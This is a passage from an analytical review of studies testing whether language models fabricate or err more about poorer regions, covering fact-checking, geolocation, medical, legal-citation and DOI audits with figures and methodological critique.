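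Models still did better on places whose names were more predictable to them, which Holtermann and colleagues take as a sign that the names occurred often in training. More coverage can therefore help with individual places even when regions with less coverage score higher on average. The test measured accuracy and did not count fabrications separately from other failures, so it supports only the narrower point that poorer regions don't always get worse answers.

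*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) compares results for Beijing, London and New York with those for Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, a city in Bolivia. Models performed worse on the second group, which is the usual pattern. The test used a measure of hallucination and still did not reproduce the reversal. With three cities in each group, however, it can't separate the effect of wealth from the effects of size, language or local geography.

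## Tests on fact-checked claims, encyclopedic questions and routes

Besides testing models on official statistics, researchers have compared regions by asking models to judge news claims, compile lists from Wikipedia, name the country at a pair of coordinates, fill in the missing part of a journey and answer medical exam questions. In most of these tests, models do better on richer regions, and they usually do worst on Africa. But only the coordinates test comes close to measuring fabrication, and some results, especially for South America, don't fit a simple link between total training text and performance.

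### Why a wrong verdict is not a fabrication

In a fact-checking test, the model reads a statement and replies that it is true, false or unclear. If it rates a false rumour about an election as true, it has made an error but has not made up a specific false fact itself. It can also answer correctly without knowing anything about the event, by luck or because rumours and news reports tend to differ in wording. These tests therefore show how well models tell true statements about each region from false ones, which is only indirect evidence about fabrication.

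An "unclear" verdict is in effect a refusal, although some studies count it as an error.

### Six hundred statements from six regions

For *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) collected 100 statements from each of six regions, half true and half false. The false ones came from the news agency AFP's fact-checking service, and the true ones from leading newspapers in each region. The team grouped Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South, and North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North. They tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023.

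On the 300 statements from before the models' training cutoff, average accuracy was 79% for the North and 65% for the South. Latin America was an early exception. The March version of GPT-4 scored 86% there, the same as in Europe and higher than in Asia-Pacific (82%). But each region had only 50 of these statements, so one answer could change a region's score by two percentage points.

Mirza and colleagues counted "unclear" verdicts as wrong. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% to 75%, and its regional gap grew from 13 to 16 points. Accuracy fell because GPT-4 had become more cautious. Its "unclear" verdicts rose from 28 to 54, while its other errors fell from 27 to 22. When the team removed the "unclear" option, the models did much worse on the statements they had previously called unclear than they had on the rest, so they seem to have answered "unclear" on the harder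 ones.

### The 29.5% gap

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, replaced 48 of the statements and tested three newer models. They report that accuracy was 29.5% higher for the Global North. This is a relative difference, not a gap in percentage points. It is the average of nine ratios of Northern to Southern accuracy, one for each model in three set-ups, and in two of those set-ups the models could also read Wikipedia or the original article. When they had only the statement, Northern accuracy was 24% higher in relative terms, or 16 points:

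| Region | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 75% | 97% | 96% |
| Europe | 76% | 92% | 87% |
| Asia-Pacific | 73% | 87% | 84% |
| Latin America | 60% | 82% | 83% |
| Middle East | 63% | 85% | 76% |
| Africa | 43% | 66% | 67% |

Africa accounts for much of the gap between North and South. Without Africa, the gap shrinks from 19.3 to 13.2 points for GPT-4o, from 14.3 to 8.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 13.7 to 9.5 for Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 was almost as accurate about Latin America as about Asia-Pacific.

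Coelho and colleagues also counted "unclear" as wrong, but they published separate totals for each kind of verdict. These totals aren't broken down by region. Combined with the regional accuracy figures, though, they limit how much more often each model could have given a wrong verdict about the South:

| Model | Wrong verdicts | "Unclear" | Extra wrong verdicts about the South |
|---|---|---|---|
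| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 30.7% | −8.7 to +8.7 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.0% | 8.2% | −2.0 to +14.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 1.2% | +11.3 to +16.0 points |

Of the three models, only Llama 3.3 certainly gave more wrong verdicts about the South. GPT-4o had the largest accuracy gap but gave only 26 wrong verdicts in total. Even if all 26 concerned the South, more than half of its gap would come from answering "unclear" more often.

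### How a lean towards "true" changes the gap

Llama 3.3 rated 375 of the 600 statements as true, although only 300 were. In 89 of its 100 wrong verdicts, it accepted a false statement. GPT-4 showed the same tendency in March 2023, when it accepted 27 false statements and rejected no true ones.

A lean like this can change a regional gap even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model has learned enough to judge 80% of Northern claims and 50% of Southern ones, and half of the claims in each region are true. The numbers are invented:

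| Reply when the model can't judge | Accuracy, North | Accuracy, South | Wrong verdicts, North | Wrong verdicts, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unclear" | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| "True" | 90% | 75% | 10% | 25% |

The model always replies "true", so it gets half of the unknown claims right by luck. This halves the accuracy gap, from 30 points to 15, but creates a 15-point gap in wrong verdicts. Llama 3.3's results (89% and 75%, with few "unclear" verdicts) closely resemble the second row, while GPT-4o's are more like the first.

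A tendency to favor one answer can also produce a gap in accuracy when the model knows the same amount about both regions. If 70% of the Northern claims and 30% of the Southern ones are true, a model that can judge 60% of the claims from each region and answers "true" to the rest will score 88% for the North and 72% for the South. Global-Liar's equal split of true and false statements prevents this particular problem.

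### Five thousand claims and nine models

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative fact-checking study for this question because it separates wrong verdicts from refusals within each region. The team gathered 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated as true or false. They tested nine models on these claims: three versions of Llama 2, two Mistral models and four OpenAI models. Human annotators sorted most of the replies into "true", "false" and "other". The "other" category includes refusals, but also hedged answers such as "likely true", partial verdicts and irrelevant replies.

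For the regional comparison, Qazi and colleagues drew 1,000 claims about the Global North and 1,000 about the Global South, again half true and half false. Their three measures closely match those used for fabrication. The certainty rate is the share of claims on which the model gave a verdict. Selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that were right, so subtracting it from 1 gives the error rate per attempt. Abstention-friendly accuracy counts right verdicts and "other" as successes, so subtracting it from 1 gives the error rate per question.

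| Model | Verdicts per 1,000 Northern claims | Verdicts per 1,000 Southern claims | Wrong verdicts per claim, South compared with North |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 509 | 224 | Fewer |
| GPT-3.5 | 509 | 272 | Fewer |
| GPT-4 | 482 | 205 | No significant difference |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 721 | 501 | No significant difference |
| Llama 2 70B | 800 | 598 | No significant difference |
| o1-preview | 781 | 636 | No significant difference |
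| Mistral 7B | 984 | 979 | No significant difference |
| Llama 2 13B | 961 | 874 | More |
| Llama 2 7B | 958 | 872 | More |

When they gave a verdict, six of the nine models were significantly less accurate about the South, five of them by 6% to 12%. But the models gave fewer verdicts about the South, so the usual gap disappears in five models and reverses in two when errors are measured per claim rather than per verdict.

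GPT-4o's verdicts were right up to 89% of the time, depending on the prompt. Its accuracy was 3.9% lower for Southern claims, but the difference was not statistically significant. If 89% of its Northern verdicts and 85% of its Southern ones were right, it gave about 56 wrong verdicts per 1,000 Northern claims and 34 per 1,000 Southern ones, because it gave verdicts on a smaller share of the Southern claims. The two smallest Llama models gave verdicts on 87% of Southern claims, so their lower accuracy led to more wrong verdicts.

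Smaller models generally gave verdicts more often and were wrong more often. Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. The pattern could worsen regional gaps, since organisations with little money tend to use small, cheap models. But size doesn't fully explain the gaps, since Mistral 7B gave a verdict on nearly every claim in both regions and neither of its error rates differed significantly between them.

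The prompt probably encouraged refusals, because the number of verdicts matches the team's results from prompting models to answer "True" or "False" only when absolutely certain. If the team had required a verdict, GPT-4o could well have been wrong more often about the South.

Some claims also needed context that the models didn't have. If a claim named no place, annotators could assign it to the country of the organisation that had checked it. For example, the team assigned "We are one of the four countries that consume more sugar in the world" to the South because an Argentine organisation had checked it. A model that isn't told which country "we" refers to is right not to give a verdict. If such claims are more common in the Southern sample, some of the extra refusals reflect missing context rather than missing knowledge.

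### Lists from Wikipedia

Tests that ask a model for facts instead of verdicts give it the chance to fabricate. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 English questions whose answers are lists of at least three items. Annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables on topics such as sport, politics, films and travel.

One question is which films won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for best feature between 2017 and 2022. In Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's example, a model named three of the four winners and fabricated a win for *Wonderlus*, which had only been nominated.

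The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75. If the model had left out *Wonderlus* and named only the three winners, precision would be 1 and F1 would rise to 0.86. The scoring therefore penalises invented items, but a refusal scores zero, the same as a list of four invented films.

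Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 60.7%, and the best result without extended reasoning was 36.5%, from GPT-5.4. Models generally did best on questions about South America, North America and Europe, and worst on those about Africa and Asia. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report this ranking only for F1, so a low score for a region could mean that models invented more items, left more out or refused more often.

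The regional samples are also very uneven. The United States accounts for 78% of all questions. South America has about 180, of which 120 are about Brazil, and Africa has about 285, of which 240 are about Egypt and South Africa. The African result is therefore weak evidence about most of the continent, and it might have been even lower with more questions about smaller economies.

South America's high rank is hard to explain by coverage. Going by web addresses, Common Crawl has three times as many pages from Asia as from South America. More than 90% of the Asian questions were about China, India, Indonesia, Japan or the United Arab Emirates, so they didn't focus on obscure places. Differences in topic could explain some of the ranking. Every model in the topic analysis did best on travel and worst on lifestyle, and the regional comparison doesn't adjust for how many questions each continent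 had on each topic. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also warn that the gaps reflect both knowledge of a region and how well English text covers it.

### Naming the country at a pair of coordinates

Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, used the same question everywhere. They picked 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries, gave four open models the latitude and longitude, and asked which country each point was in. The share of correct answers was:

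| Continent | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6% | 66% | 24% | 56% |
| North America | 10% | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| Oceania | 19% | 48% | 35% | 41% |
| South America | 6% | 47% | 30% | 27% |
| Asia | 7% | 39% | 13% | 28% |
| Africa | 5% | 17% | 8% | 9% |

The prompt told the models to answer "not available" if they didn't know, but they almost never did. Missing or unusable answers made up less than 2% of the total for every model. Nearly all errors were therefore specific wrong countries, and the fabrication rate per question was close to 100% minus accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, that means about 83% for Africa and 34% for Europe. (The software extracted only a country code from each reply, so this may include some answers in which the model expressed doubt.)

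This is the clearest evidence among these tests that models can fabricate more about regions with less coverage. The models did much worse in Africa than in Europe, and country size doesn't easily explain the gap. African countries are larger on average, so a rough idea of where a point lies should more often be enough to name the right one.

The models could roughly locate the points. Llama 3 8B placed 79% of the African points somewhere in Africa, and the two countries it named most often overall were South Africa and Mozambique. It seems to have identified the general area and then chosen a more familiar country, much as BERT filled blanks with "China". Texts rarely state which country a random point is in, so the models had to estimate the answer, and the result may not apply to facts that a model could have memorised.

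Scores for South America were again higher than its total amount of text would suggest. Both Llama 3 models scored higher there than in Asia, and the 70B model also scored higher there than in Europe. The test gave every country equal weight, so text per country is a better measure of coverage than text per continent. Each continent's share of Common Crawl pages, divided by its number of countries in the test, is about 0.8% for Europe, 0.2% for both South America and Asia, and 0.01% for Africa. These figures give no reason to expect lower scores for South America than for Asia, but coverage can't explain why the 70B model did worse in Europe. South America's few, large countries may be easier to tell apart.

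Llama 2 7B did about equally badly on Europe and Africa, which suggests that a model needs to know something about a task before a regional gap can appear. The 70B version of Llama 3 did worse than the 8B version on all six continents in the table, so a larger model isn't always more accurate.

### Filling in missing parts of routes

Models showed regional gaps in a navigation test even when they had a map. For *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2025) collected more than 4,000 journeys that people recorded and uploaded to OpenStreetMap, a public map. They removed a section of each journey, gave the model a description of the surrounding roads, and asked it to reconstruct the missing section. The main score reflects how much of the reconstructed and true routes lie within 10 metres of each other. GPT-4.1 scored 63.3, close to Google Maps' 65.0.

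Seven language models did worse on regions the team classed as Global South than on those it classed as Global North, with differences of up to 50% between Africa and North America for Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. However, the team used an unusual grouping that put Southeast Asia, including Cambodia and Vietnam, in the North, and Oceania, including Melbourne and Sydney, in the South.

The exception was GPT-4.1, which did unusually well on South Asia. Truong and colleagues attribute this mainly to hiking trails in Bhutan and suggest it could be a bias specific to this model. The test set contains only three journeys from Bhutan, so chance is at least as good an explanation, and the result is weak evidence against the coverage account.

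The regional gap doesn't strongly support that account either. The relevant roads were in the prompt, so a model could do well without having read anything about the place. Models also reconstructed bus, car and bicycle journeys better than walks and hikes, which follow roads less closely. The mix of these activities differed between regions, so a region with many hikes would score lower even if the models knew it well.

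The models had to produce a route, and the study doesn't report refusals. A route can be wrong without being fabricated, since the traveller may have taken a detour that nobody could predict. Naming a road that doesn't exist would be closer to fabrication. The models rarely did this, as 97.8% to 99.8% of the roads and junctions they named were in the map data they had received.

### When questions differ in difficulty

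The problem of comparing unlike questions is most obvious in *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a set of 15,275 medical questions from 16 countries. The team tested 30 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions from African medical schools. GPT-4o did best with 79%, about 9 points below its score on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The gap was about 6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 15 for Google's small Gemma 2B.

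Models did better on questions that mentioned an African city or country than on questions that didn't, although they should do worse on them if they know less about medicine in Africa. Olatunji and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but they point out that medical trainees wrote most of the questions with place names, and that these were probably easier than the professors' questions. A place name can also be a clue, because a patient's recent travel to Uganda, for example, makes some diagnoses much more likely.

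Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. Models scored differently on expert questions from South Africa and Nigeria, but many of the South African questions were about paediatrics, a hard subject for the models, while the Nigerian ones included a lot of pathology and obstetrics. The chance of guessing correctly also differs between the US exam and the African questions, because the US questions have four options and the African ones have between two and five. The multiple-choice format measures only accuracy, because a model picks from the given answers and can't invent one.

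General benchmarks can have this problem too. *SimpleQA Verified* traced a cluster of questions about Colombian towns in SimpleQA to a single contributor. A later audit of the same benchmark, *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), found that 362 of its questions (8.4%) concern the Global South, and that 117 of those ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. A model can't work out founding dates from other facts. A low score for the Global South on SimpleQA could therefore reflect the difficulty of recalling obscure dates more than a lack of knowledge about poorer countries.

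Asking the same question about every place, as Stillman and Kruspe did, removes differences in topic and format. It doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, as the questions about electricity access and time zones showed. Where researchers can't ask identical questions, they can at least compare questions of the same type from the same kind of writer. In AfriMed-QA, that would mean taking trainees' questions within each medical specialty and comparing those that name an African place with those that don't.

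## Audits of legal answers and academic references

When a model cites a journal article or a section of a law, anyone can look it up. If the article doesn't exist, or the section covers something else, the model has given a specific false answer. Audits of such citations therefore come closer to measuring fabrication than tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. But the audits differ in what they check, and the main comparison of richer and poorer countries checked only the articles' identifiers.

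### The same legal problem in three cities

Laws are hard to compare across countries because legislatures divide up the same subject in different ways. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, avoided this by starting from practical problems. They took 100 posts from a Reddit forum for legal advice, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each post as a short scenario without local terms, then asked three models how the law would deal with it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. In one scenario, a landlord still hasn't returned a deposit 45 days after the lease ended.

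The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had to answer the question, cite the exact section of a law and summarise that section. The team asked every question ten times and graded the most frequent reply. Two lawyers looked up the cited sections and compared them with the summaries.

Only the errors that the lawyers graded as major are clearly fabrications. For the deposit question in Los Angeles, one model gave the right rule (21 days) but cited the wrong subsection, which was a minor error. Asked about a defendant in Sydney who flees before a final court date, a model cited a real section and wrote that it lets the court issue an arrest warrant. This was a major error, because the section is about offenders who challenge the loss of their parole.

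| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 138 | 105 | 88 |
| Minor error | 64 | 52 | 45 |
| Major error | 72 | 112 | 138 |
| "No law applies" | 26 | 31 | 29 |
| All errors per question | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major errors per question | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Major errors per attempt | 26% | 42% | 51% |

The gap is wider for major errors than for all errors, and it barely depends on whether the denominator includes the "no law applies" replies. The lawyers didn't grade these replies, which resemble refusals but are claims that could be false. Even if all 26 were false for Los Angeles and all 29 were right for Sydney, the rates of major errors would still be 33% and 46%.

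The order of the three cities was less consistent across models. GPT-4o made major errors in 13% of its answers about Los Angeles, 40% about London and 38% about Sydney. Gemini's rates were 34%, 36% and 54%.

Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that didn't exist. The models could evidently name real laws in all three cities but often could not describe a given section accurately. This resembles the earlier examples of half-known names.

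### Possible causes of the legal gap

Curran and colleagues did not try to establish why the rates differed. They suggest that larger jurisdictions may have more text about their laws, since California has 39 million people and New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, has 8 million. Their results by subject give some support to this:

| All errors per question | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
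|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |

In Australia, employment and family law are mainly national, while housing, crime and traffic law mostly belong to the states. Answers for Sydney were worst on the state subjects, but slightly better than those for Los Angeles on employment. Errors appeared in 39% of the answers that cited the national Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act. This comparison is useful evidence because the city and country are the same, and the main difference is whether the law is national or state.

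The gap between Sydney and London depends on very few laws. Without the 32 answers about the Residential Tenancies Act, Sydney's overall error rate falls from 61% to 56%, close to London's 55%.

How each place organises its laws could also matter. California puts most of its family law into one code, while English family law is spread over several acts. Across all subjects, the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Choosing the right law may have been easier in Los Angeles, but this can't explain why Sydney did worse than London. The scenarios may also suit American law better. The forum's users are probably mostly American, since the team had to remove terms such as "DMV", the American name for a vehicle licensing office.

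The study shows that fabrication can differ a lot within the Global North. All three cities are in rich, English-speaking countries, so the results don't cover what happens in poorer countries.

### Courts within the United States

Fabrication rates can also differ within one country. In the earlier study *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 cases each from the US Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 questions such as who wrote an opinion and whether it upheld the lower court's ruling. On questions with a known answer, the share of false replies ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These are rates per question, and refusals, which were rare, did not count as false.

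The models did best on questions about Supreme Court cases and worst on those about district court cases. Some of this difference comes from the questions themselves, since one task was to name the court that decided a case. The citation in the prompt revealed the court's level, and there is only one Supreme Court but 13 federal appeals courts and 94 district courts, so the models had far more wrong answers to choose from at the lower levels.

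Comparing appeals courts with one another avoids this problem. The models gave the fewest false answers about the courts whose regions include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine, and tended to do worse on those in the middle of the country. They did worst on the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential. A court's prominence therefore does not reliably predict how often models fabricate answers about it, even among courts of the same kind.

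For individual Supreme Court cases, prominence was more informative. False answers became much less common above roughly the 90th percentile of prominence, which Dahl and colleagues measured by how central a case is in the network of legal citations. When models named the wrong author of an opinion, Llama 2 overused Joseph Story and PaLM 2 overused John McLean, much as BERT overused the names of frequently mentioned countries.

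The study also found that all four models were more confident than their accuracy justified, and that the gap was larger for lower courts. Such overconfidence would make penalties for wrong answers less effective on subjects with little training data, although courts are only a rough parallel to world regions.

The overall rates are out of date. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that models have improved greatly since then, but progress has been uneven. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

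Future comparisons of countries will also need to separate statutes from court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' citations to court decisions were false, compared with only 14.8% of their citations to statutes. If a model had these error rates in two countries, but statutes made up 90% of its citations in one and 50% in the other, it would fabricate 20% of its citations about the first country and 41% about the second, with no difference in its knowledge of the two legal systems. Curran and colleagues largely avoided this problem because only 1.4% of their answers cited case law.

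### References about ten countries

Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025) compared academic references across richer and poorer countries in *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*. They asked four models for journal articles about how people seek and use information in each of ten countries: five high-income (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea and Australia), two upper-middle-income (China and Brazil) and three lower-middle-income (India, Kenya and Bangladesh). They included no low-income countries.

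Each model received five requests per country, each for 20 articles with their DOIs. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that a publisher registers for an article. The models returned 3,451 references, and the team checked the DOIs against Crossref, the main registry for academic publications. The team calculated the fabrication rate per attempt, dividing the number of DOIs that Crossref did not recognise by the number of references with a DOI.

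About half of the DOIs were invalid for the United Kingdom (48%) and South Korea (50%), compared with more than 80% for India and Bangladesh. Claude 3 Haiku's rate of invalid DOIs was below 50% for high-income countries as a group but 80% or more for lower-middle-income ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's rate was about 87% for the lower-middle-income group and nearly 100% for Bangladesh. The gap between high- and lower-middle-income countries appeared for all five requests but ranged from 13 points, for articles about information needs, to about 30 points.

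The models did not offset these errors by giving fewer references for poorer countries. Gemini returned only about 11 of the 20 requested articles on average, but the number of references from the four models did not vary significantly by country. A request for a fixed number of articles can turn a knowledge gap into fabrication. If a model can accurately cite 15 suitable articles about the United Kingdom and 5 about Bangladesh, but returns 20 for each, it has to fabricate 5 references for the United Kingdom and 15 for Bangladesh.

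Model choice had the strongest association with invalid DOIs. Kim and colleagues measured the associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and found values of 0.203 for the model and 0.162 for the country's income group. Squaring these values shows that the model accounts for about 4% of the variation between individual references and income for about 3%. The two factors were therefore similar in strength, and neither predicted well whether a single DOI would work.

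Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, mistakenly credits the study's figures to a different paper, by Mugaanyi and colleagues. Naser's own audit also shows that models differ greatly. Naser checked 69,557 references from ten models against three databases, mainly by title, and could not confirm 11.4% of those from GPT-5-mini and 56.8% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate for the older Claude Haiku 3.5 was lower than for Haiku 4.5, at 48.8%. The audit compared academic fields but did not compare countries.

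### References about less-studied disorders

A small study of mental health research found a similar pattern, though it made no geographic comparison. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three disorders, one a general overview and the other on digital treatments. They then searched by hand for all 176 references in several databases and, where necessary, in the journals themselves.

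| Disorder | Fabricated references | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 4 of 68 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 | 29% |

Researchers have run more than 100 clinical trials of digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. The model fabricated more for the disorders with less research, as the coverage explanation predicts. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) applies the same idea to frequently and rarely cited papers.

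The two less-studied disorders had almost the same rate, however, so fabrication did not rise steadily as research became scarcer. The specialised review had a higher share of fabricated references than the general one for binge eating disorder (46% against 17%), but a lower share for body dysmorphic disorder (24% against 32%). With only one review for each combination of disorder and review type, these differences could easily be chance. The statistical tests also treat references as independent, although those in the same review came from a single reply.

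### What an invalid DOI can show

The hand-checked references also show why an invalid DOI is a poor test of whether an article exists. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the 35 fabricated articles, and most of these worked but led to unrelated papers. It also gave wrong DOIs for many real articles:

| | Fabricated articles | Real articles |
|---|---|---|
| DOI doesn't work | 12 | Up to 51 |
| DOI works | 21 | At least 84 |

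(The figures for real articles are limits because Linardon and colleagues did not separate DOIs that failed from those that led to the wrong paper.)

A check like the one by Kim and colleagues would have caught only 12 of the 33 fabricated articles that had a DOI. It could also have flagged 51 real articles, in which case about four in five flagged references would have been real. An invented DOI is still a specific false answer, but a much smaller error than an invented article. DOI errors on real articles were also more common for less-studied topics, rising from 27% for depression to 65% for body dysmorphic disorder. A difference between countries in the rate of invalid DOIs could therefore reflect poorer recall of identifiers, more invented articles, or both.

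Comparing countries is also difficult because some articles have no DOI. Publishers usually pay to register DOIs, and an article quoted by Stephen Downes reports that many publications from developing countries are excluded from the global flow of scientific information because they lack DOIs. In January 2023, Crossref expanded its fee waivers for organisations in the world's least economically advantaged countries, according to its *Introducing our new Global Equitable Membership (GEM) Program*. If a model recalls a real Kenyan article that has no DOI and invents a DOI because the prompt asks for one, the check counts the reference as fabricated. The check would also count it as fabricated if the publisher had registered a DOI with an agency other than Crossref.

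A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For the United Kingdom, 52% of the DOIs were valid. Assume that every British article has a DOI, that the models would do equally well on another country if all its articles had one, and that a share m of that country's articles do not. The share of invalid DOIs would then be

1 − 0.52 × (1 − m)

| Articles without a DOI (m) | Invalid DOIs | Increase over the United Kingdom |
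|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 0 points |
| 10% | 53% | 5 points |
| 25% | 61% | 13 points |
| 45% | 71% | 23 points |
| 62% | 80% | 32 points |

Missing DOIs could explain the whole 32-point gap between the United Kingdom and India or Bangladesh only if at least 62% of the Indian or Bangladeshi articles lacked one. Kim and colleagues cite an audit in which 45% of the references in a Kenyan eye health journal had no DOI. If the same share of the Indian or Bangladeshi articles lacked one, that could explain 23 of the 32 points.

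Missing DOIs probably contribute less to the gap than this. The Kenyan figure comes from one journal in a different field, and authors may have left out some DOIs that existed. The prompt specified articles with DOIs, and models tend to suggest widely cited work, which is more likely to have them. Missing DOIs also can't plausibly explain Gemini's result for Bangladesh, because nearly every article about the country would need to lack one. They are a good reason to doubt the size of the gap, but not its existence.

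Kim and colleagues have published the references, so another researcher could search for the titles instead of the DOIs. This would show directly whether the models invented more articles about India, Kenya and Bangladesh. For now, the study is good evidence that models give more invalid DOIs for these countries and weaker evidence that they invent more articles.

### Co-author lists by region

The regional pattern was mixed for questions about people instead of articles. In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B to list the main co-authors of 1,596 researchers from eight regions and ten academic fields. Half of the researchers were highly cited for their region and field. They scored each list by the share of real co-authors whose last names it included, using either Google Scholar or the larger database OpenAlex as the reference.

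All three models did better on highly cited researchers. With OpenAlex as the reference, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for the highly cited group and 0.35 for the other group. The difference was largest in North America for DeepSeek, in East and Southeast Asia for Llama, and in South and Central America for Mixtral. With Google Scholar as the reference, the difference was not clearly significant in Sub-Saharan Africa for DeepSeek or in North Africa for Mixtral.

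A small difference between highly cited and less-cited researchers within a region shows little about how well a model covers that region. Kalhor and Mashhadi take the smaller differences in Africa as a sign that these models cover less-cited African researchers relatively well. But the differences would also be small if the models covered highly cited African researchers poorly. A region's highly cited researchers may also have fewer citations than those elsewhere, which would make them more like the region's less-cited researchers.

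The name matching also accepted names that were only roughly similar, so a model that guessed "Li" could get credit for a co-author called "Liu". With much stricter matching, DeepSeek's average score against OpenAlex fell from 0.54 to 0.23. Guessing common surnames would earn more credit in regions where many researchers have the same or similar ones, which could distort the regional comparison.

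The study doesn't measure fabrication, because the team removed refusals and lists that the databases did not support. Some of the removed lists contained made-up names that the models labeled as illustrative, but others might have been real fabrications. Counting refusals and unsupported lists by region would answer the question more directly than the scores for the remaining replies.

### Invented references in published papers

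Some fabricated references end up in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in large academic databases and counted those they couldn't find. Some titles had always been missing because of typing errors or incomplete databases. The team therefore used the rate of missing titles before language models became common as a baseline, and attributed the later increase to the models.

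By this method, the four collections would contain about 147,000 invented references from 2025. In August 2025, an estimated 0.21% to 0.39% of references were invented in three of the collections, and 1.91% in SSRN, a server for social science, law and the humanities. These rates are far lower than those in direct tests of models, mainly because most references don't come from a model and authors catch some of the false ones. Journals catch few of the rest. Among biology preprints that later appeared in PubMed Central, 85% of the references that the team couldn't find were still in the published version.

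Zhao and colleagues compare fields, career stages, team sizes and journals in their main analysis, but not countries. They found that author names in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match an actual researcher, so many of the names are probably invented too. The researchers who did match had published 69% more papers and received 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references.

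This resembles the false credit that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave to Andrej Karpathy. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* found that, when the references are real, models favour highly cited papers even more than human authors do. If prominent researchers are concentrated in rich countries, invented references about any region could give undeserved credit to people in those countries. But this bias in who gets credit would not show that models fabricate more about either rich or poor countries.

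Counting invented references by country would not show whether models fabricate more about regions with less training data, because the count also depends on how many of a country's researchers use AI and how carefully they check the results. Counts of false citations in court have the same problem. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving false citations, 1,264 of them from 2026, but a country could have many cases because its lawyers use AI more or its judges check more citations.

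## Whether the language of the question explains the gap

Most of the tests described so far used English questions for every country, so the language of the question can't explain the regional gaps they found. But many people in Lagos or Dhaka will ask in their own language, and a model may do worse in Yorùbá or Bengali than in English on the same subject. A user in a poorly covered country can face both problems at once, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

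### Separating place from language

Researchers can separate the effect of place from the effect of language by asking about two places in two languages, such as Britain and Nigeria in English and Yorùbá. They can then compare results for both places in the same language, and for the same place in both languages. They can also check whether models do unusually well on Nigeria in Yorùbá, which would suggest that the models learned facts about the country from Yorùbá text.

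NaijaFacts comes closest to this design, because Afolabi and colleagues asked every question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Accuracy was highest in English and lowest in Yorùbá. The averages for the eight models were:

| Country in the question | English | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% |
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% |

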